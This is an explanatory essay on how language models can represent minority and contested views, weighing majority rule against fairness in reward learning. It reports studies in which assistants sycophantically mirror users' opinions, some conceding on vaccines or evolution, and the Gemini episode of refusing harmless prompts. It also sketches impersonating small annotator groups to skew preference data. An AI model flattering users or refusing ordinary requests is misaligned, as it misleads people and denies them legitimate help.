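The simplest safeguard is to decide whether a question is contested before adding perspectives to the answer. *MODS* (2025), a system that summarizes documents by treating each one as a speaker in a debate, accepts only questions with equally valid opposing positions. A developer can apply a similar check using the distinction between correct and reasonable answers. Choosing which reasonable views to include is a separate decision.

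Stating how much support each view has on a contested question helps only if the figures are accurate. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test of estimates of American opinion, even the most accurate model misplaced an average of 14 percentage points of support, nearly three times the size of a 5% minority. The figures should therefore come from a survey rather than the model's own estimates.

### Agreement with whatever the user believes

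A model that presents several views to a neutral user may drop some of them once the user takes a side. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak et al., 2024) found this tendency in five early chatbots, which agreed with opinionated statements three times as often as they disagreed.

This tendency is the basis for Vishwarupe and colleagues' objection that a model can look pluralistic overall while agreeing with each user. For pluralism to hold within a conversation, they want a model to present its view as one among several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change position only when given reasons, not because the user insists.

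In Vishwarupe and colleagues' test, users made a claim and then insisted on it without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's position 73% of the time and GPT-4o 81%. Independent coders judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's were based on reasons. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a third of the users' claims were broadly correct and the coders counted unclear cases as giving in.

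*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test because it exposed every assistant to users on both sides. A simulated user discussed 38 topics with 13 assistants in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The user supported the claim under discussion, opposed it or was undecided, and either asked for the assistant's opinion or argued without asking. An assistant "mirrored" its users if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent.

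| Assistant | Mirrors when asked | Mirrors in debate | Takes one side with everyone in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 3% |

*Share of the 38 topics for six of the 13 assistants. The last column includes cases in which the assistant took a side with only two of the three users and stayed neutral with, or refused, the third.*

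The median assistant mirrored its users' views on 50% of topics when they asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued with it. Nearly all assistants mirrored users' views on euthanasia. Most did not mirror users on settled science when asked directly, but in debates some conceded to users who argued against vaccines, climate science or evolution.

Conceding to a good argument can be reasonable, and each user presented only one side. But the judge could also mark an answer as neutral if it engaged with both sides, and no assistant gave all three users such an answer on more than about 5% of topics. The models that resisted mirroring mostly took the same side with everyone, which is good on vaccines but would bring back the single-view answer on euthanasia. The results support Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument and also show that less agreement with users does not by itself produce pluralism.

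Users can have this effect without arguing or even stating an opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), 13 models commented on news about American policy. When given only the user's political label, all 13 shifted toward the position they associated with it. When the user stated an opinion instead, the share of responses that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28%. When a user labeled as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B followed the label and moved to the right. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain because the judge models agreed less when a prompt contained both a label and an opinion.

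Giving a model its own standpoint does little to stop users from shifting its answers. Fu and colleagues assigned political personas to five models, which changed where the models started but hardly changed how far a user could move them. Instructing the model to include the other side's best argument in every reply might work better, but they did not test this. Conversation history can also matter. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) asked participants whether a model's political explanations resembled their own views, and found that more context often made models more agreeable.

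Pluralism requires a model to present different perspectives when people ask what is true or what they should do, but not when they ask for help arguing one side. Someone who asks for help with a speech against a new road wants good arguments against it, and a model that keeps defending the road is no use. A developer should test a correction on questions about what is true or what to do, with users who are for, against and undecided, and check whether the model still includes the missing view after several turns.

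### One contested question, three answers

Suppose a reader in Chile asks whether the United States was right to restore diplomatic relations with Cuba in 2015. Oh and colleagues reproduce survey results from around that time, in which 79% of respondents in Chile approved, 8% disapproved and 13% gave no opinion.

A single-view answer might be: "Yes. Decades of isolation had not changed Cuba's government, and diplomatic contact makes it easier to cooperate on trade and migration." This is short and clear, and most Chileans would agree with it. But it omits the view of the 8% who disagree, so the reader does not learn that anyone holds it.

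An answer that lists both views might be: "People disagree. Some support restoring relations because isolation had failed. Others oppose it because it rewarded a government that imprisons its critics." This is still short, but a reader could easily conclude that opinion is evenly divided, when opponents make up only 9% of Chileans with an opinion. One clause per side is also too little to explain why an informed person would hold either view.

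An answer could say who holds each view, how common it is and what the best reasons for it are, as in this example: "Most Chileans approved: 79% in a survey from the time, against 8% who disapproved and 13% who gave no opinion. Supporters' best argument is that decades of isolation had not changed Cuba's government, while contact gives ordinary Cubans more income and outside information. Opponents' best argument is that the United States gave up leverage without securing free elections or the release of all political prisoners. The two sides disagree partly about what works, which evidence can help answer, and partly about whether to deal with such a government at all."

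This answer corrects the impression of an even split and gives the 8% an argument they might recognize as their own. It is also nearly four times as long as the list, and it needs a survey, which many questions lack. The size of the minority depends on the population surveyed, since 24% of Mexicans disapproved, three times the share in Chile. Neither figure includes Cubans, who have the most at stake. The survey recorded positions but not reasons, so the model has to supply the arguments and may caricature them. People who opposed the policy should check those arguments.

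The three answers also differ in how the conversation may continue. If the reader replies that restoring relations betrayed Cuba's dissidents, a model that gave the single-view answer may simply switch sides and again present only one view. After the attributed answer, a good reply would acknowledge this as a serious reason to oppose the policy, still present the supporters' case, and keep the 79% figure unless the reader offers newer data. The attributed answer doesn't guarantee such a reply, so a developer has to test the model's second response too.

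## When fairness to a minority conflicts with majority preference

Including the view of the 8% of Chileans who disapproved gives other readers only a few extra sentences to read. Other corrections burden them more. If a model has room for only one answer, or if an answer that suits one group disappoints another, someone has to decide whose preference prevails. Majority rule is the obvious default, but each of the serious arguments for it depends on premises that hold for only some questions.

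### The case for following the majority

The simplest argument for siding with the majority is that more people get the answer they prefer. In the earlier example, 80% of people value answers A, B and C at 10, 7 and 0, and the other 20% value them at 0, 6 and 10, so always giving A gives 80% of people their favorite. This argument is decisive only if everyone has to get the same answer and has about the same amount at stake. If the model can tell which group a user belongs to, it can often give each group its own favorite.

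Majority rule also treats people as equals. The economist Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single change of mind break a tie. Moving away from the majority's choice for the minority's sake seems to count the minority's members more than once.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted that a minority must lose when a parliament votes, since a parliament can pass only one version of a law. But he argued that every group, including the minority, should have seats in proportion to its numbers. A model's answers to millions of people are more like the seats than the law, because they can vary and one answer can contain several views. An AI agent that books one restaurant for ten colleagues is closer to the vote, because it has to choose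 a single option.

Mill also showed that majority rule in two stages can produce minority rule. Suppose a developer finds the majority's answer in each of 100 equally populous countries, then adopts the answer that wins in 51 of them. If that answer has 51% support in those countries and none elsewhere, the model follows the preference of about 26% of people.

The case for following the majority is stronger on factual questions. If 11 annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time. With 101 annotators, it is right about 98% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues mention this accuracy as one benefit of consulting many people. But following the majority reduces accuracy when most people share a misconception. If each of the 11 annotators is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 25% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply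 to questions without a correct answer.

Defenders of majority rule can also appeal to democracy, since a company that overrules what most people want is imposing its own values. This argument supports consulting the public, but it does little to justify following a pool of contracted annotators, who are not an electorate. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill warned that "the will of the people" in practice means the will of "the most numerous or the most active part" of them. In preference data, the most active part is whoever supplies the most comparisons.

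A more technical argument starts from the fact that developers know little about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues review a proof about annotators who each make one comparison, following the Bradley-Terry formula, where η measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. For large η, any method can produce a policy whose average benefit is only about 2/η of the best possible. Nash learning from human feedback, which always gives the Condorcet winner (the answer that beats every other by majority vote) if one exists, never does worse than this. RLHF without a KL penalty has a worst case at least twice as bad. Following head-to-head majorities is therefore a cautious choice when the data are poor and the goal is the highest average benefit, but the proof does not address how that benefit is divided.

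### The case against

People usually accept losing a vote because they expect to win others. Suppose a model settles 100 questions by majority, with 80% on the winning side each time. If the losing 20% is chosen at random for each question, each person loses about 20 times, and fewer than one in 1,000 loses more than 35 times. If the same people are always in the minority, they lose all 100 times. On average, 80% of people are satisfied in both cases, so a developer who looks only at this average cannot tell them apart.

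A defender of majority rule can correctly reply that few people are in the minority on everything. A developer can check this by counting how often the same annotators are outvoted. If different annotators are outvoted on different questions, the case for a correction is weaker.

The second objection is that a minority may have more at stake. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first. With only one comparison per annotator, a developer cannot tell whether a 50–50 split between two answers means that everyone is indifferent or that the population is divided into two groups with strong opposing preferences.

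Asking each person for a second comparison can help separate indifference from strong preference. If people who don't care choose at random, their two choices on the same question will match half the time, while committed opponents will choose the same way twice. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator reveal the whole mix of preference types. A developer who collects both comparisons no longer needs to use the majority as a stand-in for strength of feeling.

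Scale makes both problems worse. Mill thought that pressure from public opinion could be harder to bear than a bad law because it "leaves fewer means of escape". Someone who dislikes their town's newspaper can read another, but switching models may help less, because Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models tend to give similar answers. Users can partly address this with settings and custom instructions, but those do not help people when someone else asks a model about them.

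Mill's best-known argument concerns the majority's own interests. Silencing an opinion harms "those who dissent from the opinion, still more than those who hold it", because they lose either a truth or a clearer understanding of why the opinion is wrong. The values in the A/B/C example don't include this loss, since they record only how much people like each answer. But Mill was defending the freedom to speak, and a model that omits an opinion doesn't stop anyone from expressing it. His view that humanity had no right to silence even one dissenter therefore doesn't imply that a model must include every dissenting opinion in every answer.

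Many defenses of prioritizing the worst-served group draw instead on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that people would choose rules favoring the worst-off if they didn't know what position they would occupy in society. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the average, disagreed. Someone with an 80% chance of belonging to the majority expects a value of 8 from always getting A and only 6.36 from the MaxMin policy. Rawls replied that nobody should gamble with basic liberties and life prospects. That is a good reply for an AI system that affects access to housing or medical care, but a weak one for a system that recommends movies.

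Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, apply ideas from both Mill and Rawls to reward models. They measure efficiency by the average error across users and equality by the largest error for any user. Predicting every choice by coin toss limits the largest error to 50%, but it is useful to no one, and neither is a reward model that gives every answer the same score.

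One of their measures, the Atkinson index, is also unsuited to Rawls's purpose. It comes from research on income, where more is better, and its most extreme form depends only on the poorest person. Gowaikar and colleagues apply it to errors, where less is better, so the extreme form depends on the best-served user. If three users have errors of 10%, 30% and 50%, the index is 0.67. It is still 0.67 if the errors are 10%, 40% and 40%, although the worst-served user is better off. Applying the same formula to accuracy gives 0.29 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, which correctly reflects the improvement.

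### What the minority's gain costs

Always giving A yields a population average of 8, and the MaxMin policy yields 6.36, so the switch costs 1.64 points per person on average. Each member of the majority loses 3.64 points and each member of the minority gains 6.36. The switch breaks even when a point to the minority counts w times as much as a point to the majority, where

0.2 × w × 6.36 = 0.8 × 3.64

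which gives w = 2.3. The same calculation works for other policies.

| Policy, compared with always giving A | Majority loses | Minority gains | Average falls by | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Always B | 3 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| MaxMin | 3.64 | 6.36 | 1.64 | 2.3 |
| Each group's favorite, in proportion to its size | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

*Losses and gains are per person in each group.*

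At a weight of 2.3, MaxMin is as good as always giving A, but always giving B is better than either. Most of the minority's gain comes from the compromise, B, and MaxMin mixes in a little C to make the two groups exactly equal. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to C takes 0.07 from each member of the majority and gives 0.04 to each member of the minority. Because the majority is four times as large, the move is worthwhile only if a gain to the minority counts more than seven times as much as an equal loss to the majority. Always giving B is the best policy for any weight between 2 and 7.

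The price also depends heavily on the minority's size, although the MaxMin policy itself stays the same.

| Minority's share | Average falls by | Break-even weight for MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.64 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 2.64 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 3.14 | 10.9 |
| 1% | 3.54 | 56.6 |

*The cost of switching from always A to MaxMin, with each group's values unchanged.*

One reason for a weight above 1 is that improvements may matter more to someone who has little. If the benefit grows with the square root of a group's value, for example, the first point adds about six times as much benefit as the tenth. Even then, always giving B scores highest at 2.606, followed by always giving A at 2.530 and MaxMin at 2.523. Supporters of the average can object that the original values should already include any such effect. A developer who adds a weight should therefore say what it represents, such as higher stakes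 that the survey did not measure or a moral priority for people who are badly served.

### When there is no majority preference

The argument for following the majority assumes that a majority prefers one answer to each of the others. With three or more answers, there may be no such answer. Suppose a third of people rank them A, B, C; a third rank them B, C, A; and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever answer the model gives, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative.

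No single reward can describe such preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show why in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, using the same two-to-one cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-to-one win requires a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69. The gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A would then add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, so the reward doesn't reflect the strong preferences.

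Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can match every majority preference between two answers only if those preferences contain no cycles, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also prove that when at least three annotators rank the answers at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three annotators and three answers, only 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations of rankings form a cycle, but adding answers creates many more sets of three in which one can occur.

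A cycle among unpopular answers does no harm if one answer, the Condorcet winner, still beats each of the others. But a Condorcet winner also becomes less likely as the number of answers grows. Quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the chance of one with three annotators, and cuts it to almost a quarter of its previous value with a large panel.

These results depend on each annotator's ranking being an independent draw from the same distribution. Real disagreements have more structure. If rankings are single-peaked, for example, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. When more than half of people share a first choice, as in the 80/20 example, that choice wins under majority rule, so cycles are a problem mainly when no option is the first choice of a majority.

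Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three voting rules pick three different answers from the same votes. Among 23 people, four rank the answers ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB, and two CBA. The Borda rule picks C. Instant-runoff voting removes C, which has the fewest first choices, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the ranked-pairs rule ignores the narrowest majority, A over B, and picks B.

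Every voting rule has some difficulty of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent ranking and respects unanimous preferences must either let one person dictate the result or make the ranking of two options depend on people's opinions of the others. So what a developer takes to be the majority's preference can depend on which candidate responses the annotators saw.

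Nash learning from human feedback gives each answer in the symmetrical cycle a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that it keeps several answers whenever there is no Condorcet winner, and they present this as a way to preserve minority preferences. But the protection is haphazard, because whether a minority keeps its answer depends on how other people disagree with one another.

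Dong and colleagues also argue that a more detailed reward model may not be better. The model represents each answer as a set of features and then scores those features. They split its error into two parts, one from treating different answers as the same and one from preferences that no single score can fit. Adding features reduces the first part and tends to increase the second. If the features cannot distinguish A from C in the cycle, the model has no cycle to fit, but it also cannot represent people's preference for C over A.

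In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The trade-off alone cannot explain this, because a model that can distinguish more answers can still give two of them the same score, so its lowest achievable error on the whole population cannot rise. Imperfect fitting or limited data must also contribute. For minority views, a coarse description hides the conflict without reducing it, so a developer should prefer the richer description and handle the cycles with a method other than a single reward.

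### Small groups and strategic claims

Under MaxMin, unlike majority rule, a tiny group can greatly change the policy. Suppose 0.1% of people value only a fourth answer, D, which is worth 10 to them and nothing to anyone else. The MaxMin policy then gives D 39% of the time, and everyone else's value falls from 6.36 to 3.89. Nash welfare with population weights gives D 0.1% of the time. A group this small could be sincere, but someone could also have found it by searching the data for the people the current policy suits least, and any large population contains such people.

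A group can also gain by exaggerating its preferences. If the 20% minority claims that the compromise, B, is worth 4 instead of 6, MaxMin raises the probability of C from 9% to 23%. The minority's true value rises from 6.36 to 6.92, and the majority's falls to 5.38. Mill described the same problem in party politics, where a faction that "holds out more obstinately than the rest" can force its candidate on everyone else. But exaggerating too much can backfire. If the minority claims that B is worth nothing, the policy switches to an even mix of A and C, which gives both groups only 5.

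Small groups are also easy to impersonate. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons and an attacker adds 100 false ones under its name, the false comparisons make up about 1% of the pooled data but half of the group's data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say group-weighted training becomes dangerous at around 5% corrupted annotations, but they report no experiment measuring this threshold. The example above suggests that it depends mostly on the size of the smallest group.

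Kim and colleagues' limits on what a group can gain by lying apply to their proportional rule, not to MaxMin, so a developer who uses MaxMin needs other safeguards. The most useful are fixing the groups before looking at any results, requiring a minimum group size, confirming a group's preferences with newly recruited members, and capping how much one person can count. In the 80/20 example, a cap of 7 or less keeps the result from moving past the compromise. A minimum group size excludes some sincere minorities, who are better included through proportional representation or an attributed sentence in the answer.

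### Hard cases

Majority preference is easiest to defend on questions of style. If most users like long answers, long answers are a sensible default, provided that anyone can switch to short ones and the setting is saved. Accessibility is an exception, because a complicated table that many readers may slightly prefer can make an answer unusable for someone who relies on a screen reader. That person has much more at stake, so a simple layout should be the default unless the table is essential.

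The size of a majority doesn't show who is right about a contested value. If 70% of a country supports the death penalty, a model has good reason to report that, but it should not leave out the other side. Majority preference can count for more when a system has to act. For example, an AI agent that moderates a forum must either remove a post or leave it up, and the forum's members or owners can legitimately settle the rule by vote. The losing side should still be able to see the reasons and ask for a review.

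Sometimes the majority wants something that harms the minority. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point each from jokes about an ethnic group, and the group's members, who make up the other 20%, lose 3 points each. The average effect is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so maximizing the average would mean allowing the jokes. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may restrict people's freedom only "to prevent harm to others", which suggests considering harm before counting preferences. Bao and colleagues' proposal follows this order by putting limits on safety, legality and privacy first, so that no amount of helpfulness can compensate for breaking them.

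Such limits depend on the judgment of the people who write them. Sahoo and colleagues suggest a core of around 30 values based on human rights. This protects a minority more than its share of the votes would, but people disagree about what a right to dignity or religious freedom requires. Mill's warning against assuming we are infallible also applies, since people often justify suppressing an opinion by calling it immoral. A reasonable compromise is to limit what a model does to people more strictly than which opinions it reports. For example, it can explain that many voters oppose immigration, and why, without writing abuse about immigrants.

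The same test applies when a minority's view threatens others. Mill's example was the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. He thought anyone should be free to print it, but not to shout it at an angry mob outside a dealer's house. A model can likewise describe an extremist group's beliefs while refusing to write its recruitment material. The developer has to rule out harmful answers before calculating a fairness score. Otherwise, every refusal lowers the extremists' reward, and MaxMin training will shift toward their preferences because they appear to be the worst-served group.

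Fringe factual claims need different treatment because evidence can settle them. Presenting them as equal to well-supported claims would be false balance, however many people believe them. Mill's argument still gives a reason to discuss them, since someone who asks about a flat earth will better understand the evidence for a round one if the answer explains what believers claim and where they go wrong. Mill also insisted that even Newton's physics should remain open to challenge, so a developer who treats a claim as settled should revisit that judgment when new evidence appears.

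Finally, protecting a minority can suppress the views of a smaller minority within it. Suppose 20% of a population belongs to a religious community, and three quarters of its members take a traditional view of marriage. The other quarter, 5% of the population, dissents. A reward model fitted to the community scores the traditional answer ln 3 higher than the dissenting one. If a language model is equally likely to give either answer before tuning, then tuning it on that reward with a beta of 0.1 makes it give the traditional answer about 59,000 times as often as the dissenting one.

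Political philosopher Susan Moller Okin's 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* argued that rights granted to a cultural group can strengthen its leaders' power over women. A common reply is that people can leave a group. But users cannot leave a group that a developer assigned them to without asking, so they should be able to see and change any label that affects the answers they receive. Developers should also measure disagreement within each group before attributing a view to it.

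### Public input to a model's rules

Companies have experimented with asking the public how to decide these cases. The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. It builds on constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's creators described their own first list as fairly ad hoc.

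About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a language model and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online discussion platform. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The organizers then favored principles with a high "group-aware consensus", a score calculated by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting list and another on its own principles. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public list showed less social bias.

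The consensus score ignores the groups' sizes, which gives a minority considerable power to block principles but little power to add them. A principle with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so it ranks below one with 70% support in each group, which scores 0.49. But a principle that matters greatly to the smaller group scores only 0.095 if it has 95% support in that group and 10% in the larger one. The method finds principles that both groups support but doesn't resolve their disagreements.

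In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge model answers and compared their judgments with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes this comparison suggested and declined others. Such consultations inform a company about public opinion, but the company still decides what to change. A sample of 1,000 people will also include only about ten who hold a view with 1% support.

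Voting on principles can also produce contradictions, as Conitzer and colleagues warn. Suppose a panel must decide whether a model should include a certain view, and everyone agrees it should only if the view is both reasonable and relevant. One member thinks the view is both, a second thinks it is reasonable but irrelevant, and a third thinks it is relevant but unreasonable. A majority finds the view reasonable and a majority finds it relevant, yet two of the three members vote to leave it out. The organizers should decide in advance whether the panel votes on the criteria or on the conclusion.

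### Neutrality and overcorrection

Many developers try to avoid choosing between groups by telling their models to be neutral. OpenAI's Model Spec asks for an objective point of view by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for balanced information on contested political questions and discourages unsolicited opinions. These policies are sensible, but neutrality does not determine how much space a minority gets. In the 80/20 example, a developer could call it neutral to give each side's favorite equally often, which is worth 5 to each group, or in proportion to support, which is worth 8 to the majority and 2 to the minority.

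A correction can also go too far. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and of America's Founding Fathers, and received images that included people of color. The app also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people while the company worked on a fix. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the app to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts.

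The original aim was reasonable. A request for a picture of a doctor doesn't specify an ethnicity, and a model that always shows a white man misrepresents the profession. The mistake was to apply the same correction to requests with a historically correct answer. The correction also failed to help the groups it was meant to benefit, since some of the images showed them in Nazi uniforms. This episode concerned which people appear in pictures rather than whose opinions are represented, but a correction that adds minority views carries the same risk.

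The US government has since made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order requires models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

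Adopting a minority's perspective at the user's request fits easily within that exception, and a published policy of presenting several attributed views probably does too. A hidden weight in favor of one group is harder to defend. The order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma, so an agency could object to a correction aimed at a demographic group even if it would accept the same method for, say, a religious or political minority.

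The contract terms loosened during drafting. A software industry association representing Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, objected that models generate probable answers and cannot guarantee accuracy. It asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts", according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, issued its final contract clause around the start of October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the clause drops the list of "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request.

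The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, while the formal rulemaking continued. The next day, the Pentagon issued its own guidance, with template contract language that its branches can adapt to each purchase. Harper reports that the guidance treats compliance with the White House directives as mandatory.

The government also reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what this phrase means and that people could interpret it very differently. This ambiguity complicates the use of Overton pluralism, which deliberately presents views the user did not ask for. An official could object to an added minority view as unsolicited ideology, or to an answer that omits it as one-sided. A vendor would be safer if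 it could show that it applies the same written rule to add missing views from any part of the political spectrum.
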